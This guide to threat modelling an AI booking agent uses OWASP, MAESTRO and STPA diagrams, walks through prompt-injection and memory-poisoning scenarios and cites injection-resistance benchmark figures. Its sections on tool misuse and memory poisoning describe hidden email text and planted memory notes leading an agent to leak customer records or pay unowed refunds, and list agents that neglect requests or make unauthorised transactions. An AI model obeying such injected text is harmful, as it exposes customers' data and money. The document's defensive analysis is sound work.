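To use a threat entry, the analyst needs a diagram on which she can find where the threat would occur in her own system. An architecture diagram shows the system's parts, such as models, databases and servers, and often sorts them into layers. A control structure shows who controls what. The same threat appears in a different place on each, which affects what she notices about it. Data flow diagrams and attack trees are more useful later, when she works back from a loss.

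### Diagrams of components

The single-agent reference architecture from OWASP has five parts:

- **The application** contains the agent and carries out tasks for a user, often when the user is no longer there.
- **The agent** takes requests in ordinary language. Developers usually write it with a ready-made framework such as LangChain.
- **One or more language models** do the reasoning.
- **Services** are the functions, tools and outside systems that the agent calls.
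- **Supporting services** hold long-term memory and the documents that the agent searches.

All five are software, so the firm would have to add the manager who approves refunds. The boundaries between them are also not fixed. OWASP says that the documents an agent searches could count as tools instead, and that most developers build an agent's abilities into one piece of software rather than running them as separate services.

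The multi-agent version adds messages between agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the others. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the threat entries to such systems. The booking agent works alone, so the single-agent diagram is enough here.

MAESTRO, a threat modelling method published by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, divides the system more finely. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) sets out its seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

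| Layer | In the booking agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model |
| 2. Data Operations | The customer database and the agent's notes |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The software that runs the tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tests, and any logs the firm keeps |
| 6. Security and Compliance | Permissions and the €200 approval rule |
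| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The email, payment and booking services, and the customers |

Layer 6 spans the others. The analyst goes through the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks in through the infrastructure (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The false data then corrupts the next model update (layer 1). After looking for these attacks, the analyst rates the threats, plans countermeasures and monitors the system.

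OWASP's threat guide doesn't follow MAESTRO, partly because MAESTRO also covers threats to ordinary software and machine learning. That breadth is useful for the booking firm. The OWASP guide doesn't cover a badly protected database interface, but the analyst would have a good chance of finding one by going through MAESTRO's layers.

The seven layers are no longer the latest version. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June 2026 for open peer review, has ten. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the architecture behind it and groups the layers into three domains:

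- **Layers 1–3:** infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
- **Layers 4–7:** agency, environment and execution.
- **Layers 8–10:** governance and accountability.

Layer 4 was infrastructure in the old scheme and falls under agency, environment and execution in the new one. A hazard log that refers to "layer 4" therefore needs to state the version too. The seven-layer version is enough for the comparison below.

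### Starting from what the agent can do

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, divide an agent system into three kinds of element:

- **Components:** the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
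- **Design:** how agents connect, who has access to what, and how people monitor the system.
- **Capabilities:** what the system can do on its own, such as run code or make business transactions.

They prefer capabilities to tools as the unit of analysis because several search tools can do the same job, and one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub allows many different actions. Rules written for each tool would also soon be out of date. In the booking agent, `issue_refund` falls under business transactions and `send_email` under official communication. Both labels would still be right if the firm changed its bank or email provider.

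Every risk in the framework's register needs an element, a failure mode and a hazard. There are three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. These are useful prompts for causal scenarios, because the same unsafe action can arise from any of them. The booking agent might pay a refund it doesn't owe because it misread a date, because a stranger emailed it an instruction to do so, or because the booking system reported a cancellation that never went through.

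The framework's hazards are harder to carry over. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the impact of a failure, such as a data breach, which would be closer to a loss in STPA. They also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, which keeps a register short but is too strict for a worst-case analysis. The run of €190 refunds, for example, depends on the firm's own €200 limit, so probably no one has published a paper about it.

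### The booking agent's control structure

Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a process that others control. The booking agent is both, since it controls bookings while the manager and the firm control it.

The analyst can build the diagram from the bottom up:

1. **Start with what the losses are about.** L1 to L3 concern money, customer data and bookings.
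2. **Add the tools.** They carry out the agent's decisions and return information about the result.
3. **Add the agent.** It decides which tool to call, when, and with what details.
4. **Add the manager.** She approves or rejects refunds above €200.
5. **Add the firm.** It writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions, chose the €200 limit and can restore the database from a backup.

In the diagram below, a downward arrow is a control action and an upward arrow is feedback.

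```
FIRM
  ↓ instructions, permissions, €200 limit, restored backups
  ↑ complaints, accounts

MANAGER
  ↓ approval or rejection of refunds above €200
  ↑ the agent's requests for approval

BOOKING AGENT (process model: context and memory)
  ↓ calls to the five tools
  ↑ customers' emails, records, confirmations, errors

TOOLS
  ↓ changes to bookings, refunds, outgoing email
  ↑ current state of bookings and payments

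BOOKINGS, MONEY AND CUSTOMER DATA
```

The firm skips a level when it sets the agent's permissions without going through the manager and when it restores bookings without going through the agent.

The analyst should draw each call to `read_inbox` or `query_customers` as a control action and its result as feedback. Both tools only fetch information, but a call can still be unsafe, as it is when the agent looks up all 12,000 customers to answer one email. If she drew the tools only as feedback, she would never ask whether the call itself could be unsafe.

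The agent's process model is partly in its long-term memory and partly in its context, the text that the language model reads during the current task. If a note in memory gives a hotel's old cancellation terms, the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still pay a refund that the customer isn't owed (H2).

STPA distinguishes the process model from the control algorithm, the rules by which a controller chooses its actions. For the booking agent, the control algorithm is roughly the language model plus the firm's instructions. The distinction is less clear than in a braking system because agents don't separate data from instructions, as OWASP notes in its entry on goal manipulation. A sentence in a customer's email can change both what the agent takes to be true about a booking and what it tries to do. The analyst should consider both effects for every piece of text that reaches the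 agent.

The diagram shows two other gaps besides the small refunds that never reach the manager. Nobody at the firm sees outgoing email, so the firm would learn of a misdirected itinerary only if somebody complained. There is also no arrow labelled "stop the agent". The firm could presumably switch it off, but the diagram doesn't show whose job that is.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap when they drew a control structure from AI companies' published safety frameworks and from regulations. The documents named a controller who could expand the use of a model, but none who could reduce it. They note that the companies may have such a controller and not have disclosed it. The booking firm can find out by asking whether its own agent has one.

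### Three threats on both diagrams

The table places three OWASP threats on Huang's layers and on the control structure.

| Threat | MAESTRO | Control structure | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 Tool Misuse | Layer 7 | The agent's calls to its tools | The manager, but only for refunds above €200 |
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Layer 2 | The agent's process model | Nobody at present, since no one checks the notes |
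| T3 Privilege Compromise | Cross-layer | The permissions that the firm sets | The firm, by narrowing them |

Tool misuse is one of 13 threats Huang lists in layer 7, alongside fake reviews in marketplaces for agents. From this placement, the firm can tell that it should look at the services the agent connects to and the people who manage them. The placement doesn't distinguish a refund the firm owes from one it doesn't, because the same payment service handles both. On the control structure, the analyst can write down the action and its context: the agent calls `issue_refund` for €190 when the customer has no claim. She can then follow the arrows upwards and see that the manager would have had a chance to stop a refund of €250, but not this one.

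Huang has no entry called memory poisoning. The closest match is "data tampering", which covers changes to stored data, since "data poisoning" in layer 2 means tampering with training data. The layered diagram has an advantage here because it shows the agent's notes as a data store, which somebody administers and could restore to an earlier version. In the control structure, a false refund rule in the notes leads to an unsafe action only when the agent relies on it to pay somebody. The firm therefore has two chances to intervene, when the agent saves the note and when it issues the refund, but it currently uses neither for small refunds.

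For privilege compromise, the control structure leads the analyst to look at the firm rather than the agent. `query_customers` returns any customer's record because the firm gave it that access, so the firm's action is the one to change. But an analyst using the control structure could miss a version of this threat in which an attacker steals the database password from a server and reads the records directly. The diagram doesn't show the server, and no controller in it has done anything. An experienced STPA analyst might still think of this attack in step 4. An analyst working through the layers would consider the server anyway, and MAESTRO's cross-layer threats would prompt her to ask what an attacker could reach from there.

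Architecture layers are better for finding components, their owners and the routes between them, while the control structure is better for working out which action is unsafe, in what context, and who could have stopped it.

### Objections to control structures

One objection to control structures is that each must be drawn from scratch, which takes time, whereas MAESTRO's layers are ready-made. Khoo and colleagues argue that an in-depth assessment of every agent system is unsustainable in the long run, though they also consider MAESTRO and OWASP's guidance highly complex for developers without security training. Time matters because firms deploy agents without waiting for the analysis. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that agents are already in production while the threat models are not.

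How long the diagram takes to draw depends on its level of detail. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model of an AI company abstract because a full one would have been too dense to use, and one of their control structures still ran to 21 rows. The booking agent's diagram has five levels and would take an afternoon, mostly spent finding out who really approves what. A firm with dozens of agents could use Singapore's capabilities to decide which ones need a diagram, such as those that move money or write to customers. An agent that only searches public timetables probably doesn't need one.

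Control structures depend on the analyst, just as lists of hazards do. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for qualitative methods. Using layers reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. One analyst might put the agent's notes in layer 2 because they are data, and another might put them in layer 3 because the framework manages them. For the booking agent, a simple check is to have the manager and a developer draw the control structure separately. Comparing the drawings could reveal important differences, such as an approval step that the developer includes but the manager has never heard of.

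The booking agent is only partly open to the hardest objection, which is that an agent that picks its tools at run time has no fixed structure to draw. The booking agent decides the order of its calls as it goes, but it always chooses from the same five tools. A control structure shows the possible actions, not their sequence, so the diagram stays valid.

The objection is stronger when an agent can acquire new tools. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets them discover which tools are available. If the booking agent could add a tool for bank transfers by itself, the analyst's list of unsafe actions would be out of date as soon as it did. STPA offers no ready way to analyse systems that keep changing. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework doesn't yet fully address AI systems that modify themselves, or systems without a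 single controller.

In practice, the firm limits the agent to a list of permitted tools, and the software that runs the calls rejects calls to any other tool. This check has to be outside the language model, because an email that can change the agent's goal could also make the model ignore a rule in its instructions. Before anyone adds a tool to the list, the analyst adds it to the diagram and looks for new unsafe actions.

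If one of the agent's tools is a web browser or can run code, a list of tools isn't enough to show what the agent can do. Through a browser, it can make payments, send messages and delete bookings, depending on the site. The firm has to limit what the tool can reach, for example by allowing only certain websites and giving the agent an account with a spending limit. If the firm can't do that, the analyst should record in the hazard log that her list of unsafe actions is incomplete.

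### Linking the two diagrams

The firm can keep both diagrams and link them with a table that lists each component and the control actions that depend on it.

| Component | Layer | Owner | Control actions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | Outside supplier | Every tool call |
| Agent's notes | 2 | Database administrator | Any tool call based on a note |
| Software that runs the calls | 3 | Developers | Every tool call |
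| Approval screen | 6 | Manager | Approval or rejection of refunds above €200 |
| Payment service | 7 | Finance team | `issue_refund` |
| Email service | 7 | IT support | `read_inbox`, `send_email` |

The analyst can read the table in either direction. When the supplier replaces the language model, she looks along the top row and sees that she has to recheck every tool call. When a refund goes to the wrong person, she checks the rows that list `issue_refund` or cover every tool call to find out whom to ask about the payment service, the model, the notes and the software in between.

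## Turning a threat entry into unsafe actions, using tool misuse

After drawing the control structure, the analyst can take the catalogue's entries one at a time and ask which of the booking agent's actions each entry could make unsafe. Tool misuse (T2 in OWASP's guide) is a good entry to start with because it can affect every tool the agent has.

### The mapping procedure

1. **Identify the entry's kind.** It may be an attack, a weak permission scheme, a behaviour with no attacker, or missing evidence.
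2. **Find its place in the control structure.** The analyst notes where the threat enters and which box or arrow it changes.
3. **List the control actions it can influence.** These include the manager's and the firm's actions as well as the agent's.
4. **Ask the four STPA questions of each action.** They cover omission, the action itself, its timing or order, and its duration.
5. **Link each unsafe action to hazards and losses.** If none fits, either the action is harmless or the list of hazards has a gap.
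6. **Write the causal scenario.** It explains how the threat leads to the action and why nothing stops it.
7. **Record the entries that don't apply, with the reason.** A colleague can check "the agent works alone" a year later, but she can't check a blank row.

The analyst writes the scenario late because an analyst who starts with an attack story tends to stop at the first outcome she thinks of, which for tool misuse is usually a data leak. By asking the four questions first, she also finds outcomes such as unpaid refunds and missed deadlines.

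### Tool misuse on three tools

OWASP treats T2 as an attack, but the matching entry in its agentic Top 10, ASI02, is broader. The login software company Auth0 summarises ASI02 as an agent applying a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* lists both ambiguous prompts and injection as causes. The analyst can use one list of unsafe actions for both entries, because a refund to the wrong person is the same action whatever caused it. She records the different causes in the causal scenarios.

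On the control structure, T2 usually enters through the customers' emails and takes effect in the agent's tool calls. Three of OWASP's six scenarios for T2 describe what the agent ends up doing, such as reserving 500 seats, and are useful in step 3. The other three, useful in step 6, mainly describe how the attacker gets in, whether through the agent's memory, a database it searches or an injected prompt.

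T2 could influence all five of the booking agent's tools. The table covers the three that change something outside the agent.

| Action | Question | Unsafe action | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Not taken | The agent leaves a valid claim unpaid because an email convinced it that refunds are suspended | H4 | L1 |
| `issue_refund` | Taken | It pays €190 to someone with no claim | H2 | L1 |
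| `issue_refund` | Wrong time or order | It pays before the cancellation goes through, and the customer keeps the holiday too | H2 | L1 |
| `update_booking` | Not taken | It ignores a customer's request because a stranger has "withdrawn" it | H4 | L1, L3 |
| `update_booking` | Taken | It raises a booking from one guest to 500 | H3 | L1 |
| `update_booking` | Wrong time or order | It cancels the old dates before it has secured the new ones | H3 | L1, L3 |
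| `send_email` | Not taken | It changes a booking and doesn't tell the customer | H4 | L3 |
| `send_email` | Taken | It sends customer records to a stranger | H1 | L2 |
| `send_email` | Wrong time or order | It confirms a change that the booking system then rejects | H4 | L3 |

The table leaves out duration, which matters only for a run of calls. If the analyst treats "paying today's refunds" as the action, paying a hundred refunds of €190 is an action that continued for too long. The obvious control is a limit on the daily total, which the analyst wouldn't get from the row about a single refund.

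Two results don't clearly fall under any of the hazards. In the first, the firm acts in time on a customer's request to move her trip, but she hears nothing and may travel on the old dates. The analyst can bring this under H4 by counting a request as unfinished until the customer has a confirmation. The second result, phishing, is harder to place. If an attacker got the agent to send fake payment demands to all 12,000 customers, the customers would lose the money, not the firm. H2 covers this only if "money paid without a valid claim" includes money that customers pay, so the analyst should add that to the definition.

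The row with 500 guests adapts OWASP's example of 500 seats, in which an attacker manipulates the booking system's function call. The system uses the right tool and has permission to use it, but one number is wrong. An analyst would miss this by looking only at tool names, so she should also check the details of each call, such as the amount and recipient of a refund, the dates and number of guests in a booking, and the address and text of an email.

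The number can also be wrong without an attacker. A customer who writes that she is bringing "2 3-year-olds" might get a booking for 23 children. A limit on group size in the booking software would catch both this mistake and the attack, but a filter for malicious email would miss the mistake.

### A chain of permitted calls

The booking agent is allowed to look up customers and to send email. An attacker can steal customer data by getting it to look up customers and then email him the results, even though each call would pass a check on its own. Likewise, in OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker submits an invoice that gets the agent to export customer records and email them to him. The agent makes no further check because the email tool is a trusted function.

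To find such chains, the analyst could go through every ordered pair of tools. Five tools give 25 pairs, including each tool paired with itself. For disclosure she needs fewer, because only `read_inbox` and `query_customers` bring in private data. She then asks which tools could send that data out. Email is the obvious one, but in OWASP's copilot example the data leaves in a calendar invitation. Doshi and colleagues mention an agent that read private files on GitHub and published their contents in a public part of the site. `update_booking` would count if it has a field for special requests that the hotel reads, and so would `issue_refund` if the recipient sees a payment reference. If both count, she has six pairs to check.

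For `query_customers` followed by `send_email`, the causal scenario could read:

> A stranger emails a question about a late booking. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to include the details of everyone travelling in August. The agent treats the text as part of its task. `query_customers` returns the records because the firm has not limited it to the sender's own bookings. `send_email` accepts the stranger's address because it accepts any address. Nobody at the firm sees outgoing email, so the stranger can do the same again in September. (H1, L2. Catalogue entries: T2, T3, T6, ASI01, ASI02.)

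Besides limiting the lookup and the addresses, the firm could have somebody read a sample of outgoing email.

The same two calls can disclose data with no stranger involved. Suppose a hotel moves a guest out of an accessible room because another guest needs it. When the first guest complains, the agent looks up the reason and explains it to her, including the other guest's name and disability. The result is still H1, even though her question was fair and the agent answered truthfully.

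### From unsafe actions to rules that software can check

Doshi and colleagues work through a similar leak, that of the calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment. Turning round the user's wish for privacy and the other attendees' wish for timely news gave them two losses, a leak of private information and a late notice. They then asked which behaviour could cause each loss, chose the losses worth addressing and wrote two requirements:

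- Emails about a change contain only the essential details of the event, and private information only if the user has authorised it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells everyone else attending.

A language model can interpret these sentences, but ordinary software can't check them, so the researchers rewrote each as a specification. The first became a rule about data flow: an event's details are private to its attendees, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data its recipient isn't allowed to see. The second became a rule about the order of calls: after each `update_event`, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

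The colleagues weren't attending the medical appointment, so the first rule would have kept it out of their email. The leak happened without an attacker, and the rule would not depend on detecting one.

Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four tiers. The booking agent's column applies the same tiers to the unsafe actions found above.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data in an email to someone not entitled to it | One customer's data in an email to another |
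| Require | One email to each attendee after a change | One confirmation after each completed change |
| Allow without asking | The first such email | The first confirmation |
| Ask a person | Whether to include private information | Whether to pay a refund above €200 |

The booking firm would also want a rule that `issue_refund` can run only after a confirmed cancellation of the same booking, and only once. Software outside the agent has to enforce all these rules by intercepting each call before it runs. That software needs information about which data is private and which tools send data out. The researchers propose requiring tools to supply this information as labels under the Model Context Protocol, which currently makes such annotations optional.

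They tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and the required confirmations in place, it found none, and the modelled agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

This is stronger evidence than a test in which an agent happened to behave well, because the search covers every sequence within the limit. But the search covers only a model of the agent and assumes that the labels are correct. If a tool labelled a medical appointment as public, the rules would let it through. The researchers also had not yet built the software to intercept real calls.

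The data rule may also be too strict. The new time of the work meeting depends on the time of the appointment, so on a literal reading it is derived from private information and the agent can't send it without the user's confirmation. A developer would have to decide what counts as "derived".

For the booking firm, a rule that allows personal data to be sent only to the address on file would stop a customer who has changed her email address from receiving her data. The refund rule would allow a refund for a cancellation backed by a forged doctor's note, because the tool calls come in the right order. The analyst should add these gaps to the remaining causal scenarios.

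### Whether the model will resist

The August scenario depends on the agent following a stranger's instructions, which recent models usually don't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report results on Gray Swan's benchmark of injection attacks as the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

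| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The comparison is approximate because the companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its specific protections against injection. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the booking agent's work, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0%.

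Even so, the analyst can't count on the model to resist. The benchmark consists of fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security. It also reports a test with a stronger automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios. With 200 attempts at each scenario, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, the rate fell to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios.

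Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, since real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and may be noticed if they try repeatedly. That is less reassuring for the booking firm, because its agent replies to strangers and nobody reads the email it sends.

All the successful attacks in that test came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 10% of runs in the benchmark's tool-use scenarios. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A firm that chooses a model for its resistance to attack should therefore find out which other models might answer in its place.

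Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts also raise the chance that one will. On the benchmark, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, or about 0.07%. If every malicious email to the booking agent had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5's low rates.

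Resistance to injection doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, so a firm that worried only about malicious email would miss them. OpenAI says that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests. It also gave Astra workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where the model could do harm without an injection. Unauthorised transactions occurred at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% when the model had a policy telling it when to ask the user first. The policy made no real difference to data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

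The unsafe actions therefore stay in the analysis. The analyst can record the model's resistance as one control among several, noting the model's version, the test and the date because the figures go out of date quickly. Opus 5 scored 2.0% in the results The Decoder reported and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed the test set-up. Fable 5.1 already has a successor, released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

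### A crosswalk for all 17 threats

The table below applies the procedure to every entry in OWASP's guide, giving one typical unsafe action for each and the main hazards that could follow. It is an index to the full crosswalk, which is longer because T2 alone has at least the nine unsafe actions listed earlier.

| Threat | Place in the control loop | Typical unsafe action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
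| T1 Memory Poisoning | The agent's process model | It pays a refund under a false rule in its notes | H2 |
| T2 Tool Misuse | The agent's calls to its tools | It looks up customer records and emails them to a stranger | H1–H4 |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | The permissions that the firm sets | The agent changes a booking that isn't the sender's | H1, H3 |
| T4 Resource Overload | The tools' capacity to carry out calls | A booking change misses the hotel's deadline because the quota of calls has run out | H4 |
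| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | The agent's process model | It refuses valid refunds because of a deadline it invented | H2, H4 |
| T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | The agent's control algorithm | It follows instructions in an email and cancels bookings | H1–H4 |
| T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | The agent's control algorithm | It closes difficult requests unanswered | H4 |
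| T8 Repudiation and Untraceability | Feedback to the firm | None directly, but the firm can't trace a refund to an email | Evidence gap for H1–H3 |
| T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | The customer's request to the agent | It cancels a trip for someone posing as the customer | H1, H3 |
| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | The manager's approval | She approves an invalid €900 refund from a long queue | H2 |
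| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | The agent's reading of a request | It forwards other customers' emails after an ambiguous command | H1 |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | None | Doesn't apply: there are no other agents to exchange messages with | None |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | None | Doesn't apply: no other agent takes part in the work | None |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | None | Doesn't apply: the agent can't delegate to another | None |
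| T15 Human Manipulation | The agent's requests to the manager | She approves a refund because of a false summary | H2 |
| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | The connection between agent and tools | The agent deletes a booking after a forged message that the customer agreed | H3 |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | The tools or the model | The agent sends a correct email, and the tool copies it to an outsider | H1 |

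Some rows need a note in the log. T7's row covers only an agent that neglects requests of its own accord, and cases where an attacker causes the neglect go under T6. T16 applies if the tools connect through a protocol such as the Model Context Protocol, so the analyst has to ask the developers whether they do.

The reasons for leaving out T12, T13 and T14 all depend on the agent working alone. The analyst should reconsider these entries if the firm adds a second agent or connects this one to a hotel's agent. She can also rule out part of an entry. Of the three scenarios under T11, only the one about ambiguous email commands applies to the booking agent. One of the T2 scenarios doesn't apply as written, because the agent has no shell tool for running commands.

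### Errors that show in a crosswalk

The easiest error to spot is a hazard column that lists "prompt injection" or "tool misuse", which are threats relabelled as hazards. The firm might then install an email filter and close the hazard, even though the agent could still tell one guest about another's disability.

A crosswalk with 17 threats, 17 unsafe actions and 17 hazards is also suspect. Tool misuse leads to all four of the booking agent's hazards, and H2 can follow from false notes, a hijacked goal or a tired manager. If each threat has only one row, the analyst probably stopped at the first result she thought of. The firm would also struggle to see that one limit on daily refunds reduces the harm from several threats.

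Unsafe omissions that are missing from the table are harder to notice, because nothing in it looks wrong. A quick check is to read down the table's verbs. If the agent only sends, pays, changes and deletes, nobody has asked what happens when it does nothing. Using the catalogue makes this gap more likely, since most of OWASP's scenarios end with an agent doing something it shouldn't. The main exceptions for a single agent are the entries on resource overload and a T6 scenario in which an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis.

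The firm's own controls can also cause omissions. A filter that quarantines suspicious email will sometimes quarantine a genuine request to change a booking, and if nobody checks the quarantine folder before the hotel's deadline, the result is H4. The analyst should therefore ask the four questions about each new control, starting with what happens if it blocks something it should have let through.

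## Mapping memory poisoning to delayed unsafe actions

In the August scenario, the booking agent reads a malicious email and sends out customer records in the same session. With memory poisoning, an attacker inserts a false statement into text that the agent will read again, and the unsafe action can follow weeks later, often while the agent is helping somebody else.

### How false content gets in and comes back

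| Place | How false content gets in | When the agent reads it again | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The agent reads an email or a tool result | At every later step of the conversation | Usually one customer |
| Long-term memory | The agent saves a note | In later sessions that load or search its notes | Anyone whose request brings up the note |
| Document index | Someone adds or edits a document that the agent searches | When a question resembles the document | Anyone who asks about the subject |
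| Shared memory | One user's session writes to a common store | In other users' sessions | Everyone who uses the store |

The booking agent keeps one set of notes for all its customers, so its long-term memory is also shared memory. It has no document index, but it would get one if the firm let it search company policy documents.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which an agent comes to save something:

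- Text that it reads tells it to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it decides that the text qualifies.
- It condenses a long conversation into a summary, and the false statement survives.
- It turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

An attacker doesn't always need to give the agent a command. In one example, a network guide mentions that users normally re-enter their password at a certain web address, and the agent stores this as policy.

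How stored content gets back to the agent depends on the software. According to Dash and colleagues, the Hermes agent loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. Many systems search for notes that are close in meaning to the request, so a note about refunds tends to be retrieved when somebody asks for a refund.

By then the original email is no longer in the model's context. The note usually doesn't record where it came from, and the model reads it as background information. Summarising can also change the content before the agent reuses it, which *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls "memory laundering". For example, a stranger's claim that "your colleague said late cancellations get a refund" could become "late cancellations get a refund".

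The model's general knowledge is little help here. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers 20 models, reports that models correct planted facts that conflict with what they learned in training. But a model has probably never learned the refund terms of a small holiday firm, so it has nothing to compare the note with.

### A false process model

OWASP's T1 and ASI06 and ATLAS's T0080 all cover memory poisoning. The Thread form of T0080 affects only one conversation, but Zenity points out that a thread can continue over several sessions. For example, a false statement in an email exchange about a summer holiday could persist from March to August. For document indexes, OWASP mostly refers readers to its Top 10 for language-model applications, so a firm whose agent searches documents should check that list too.

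In the control structure, all these entries change the agent's process model. The agent then does what would be right if the false statement were true, as the Mars lander's software did. Memory poisoning therefore mostly adds causes for unsafe actions already in the analysis, rather than new unsafe actions.

To find these causes, the analyst can list the conditions under which each unsafe action would be correct. A refund, for example, is correct only if the customer is who she says she is, the booking is cancelled, the terms allow a refund and nobody has paid it already. For each condition, the analyst notes which source the agent uses to check it and who can change that source. If the agent looks up cancellations in the booking system but relies on its notes for refund terms, a planted note can give it false information only about the terms.

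She should also add "save a note" to the diagram as a control action, because an analysis based only on the five tools would miss it.

### A planted refund rule

In March, a stranger emails the booking agent an ordinary question and mentions that the firm refunds €190 on late cancellations. The agent answers the question and saves the refund claim to memory as a rule. Nothing looks wrong at this point because the agent hasn't paid out any money.

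In May, a customer asks to cancel her booking two days before her trip and wants to know if she can get any money back. Under the firm's real terms she can't, but the agent finds the note, cancels the booking and pays her €190, which is H2. The customer has been honest, and the agent has followed what looks like company policy. The stranger can also profit by making bookings and cancelling them late.

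The €200 approval rule doesn't help because the manager never sees a €190 refund. If the false rule allowed €400, the request would reach her, but the agent would describe the payment as normal for late cancellations, and she might well believe it. Software that allows a refund only after a confirmed cancellation wouldn't help either, since the customer did cancel. The payment software would have to check the terms in the booking record and reject any refund they don't allow. That would prevent wrong payments, though a false note could still lead the agent to give a customer a wrong answer.

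The rule about late cancellations leads to H2, but small changes to the note can produce the other hazards.

| Planted note | What the agent does later | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Late cancellations get €190 back | It pays a customer who has no claim | H2 |
| Refunds are suspended until September | It leaves valid claims unpaid | H4 |
| Any refund request cancels the whole booking | It cancels a family's holiday when they wanted a refund for one excursion | H3 |
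| An outside auditor needs a copy of every refund decision | It emails customers' details to the attacker | H1 |

### What the experiments found

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the case of the note about the auditor. The researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. The first email contained an instruction to forward its future replies about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, 10 of them about code.

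The assistant forwarded its replies to four of the ten emails. It had not checked its memory before replying to the other six. When the researchers changed its instructions to encourage it to check, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its handling of them did not reveal the problem.

A firm might tell its agent to check its notes first so that customers get consistent answers. In this experiment, a similar instruction doubled the attack's success, though the sample of ten emails was very small.

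Dash and colleagues point out that some attack papers from 2024 assumed the attacker could write directly to an agent's memory. In their own experiments, the attacker controls only content that the agent reads. They ran 3,240 test cases, using the same language model for the agents OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw stored the false content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the agents' design. Hermes saves more freely and always loads what it has saved.

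Email filters catch only some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters without retraining them. The best detected 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information, as the stranger's remark about late cancellations does.

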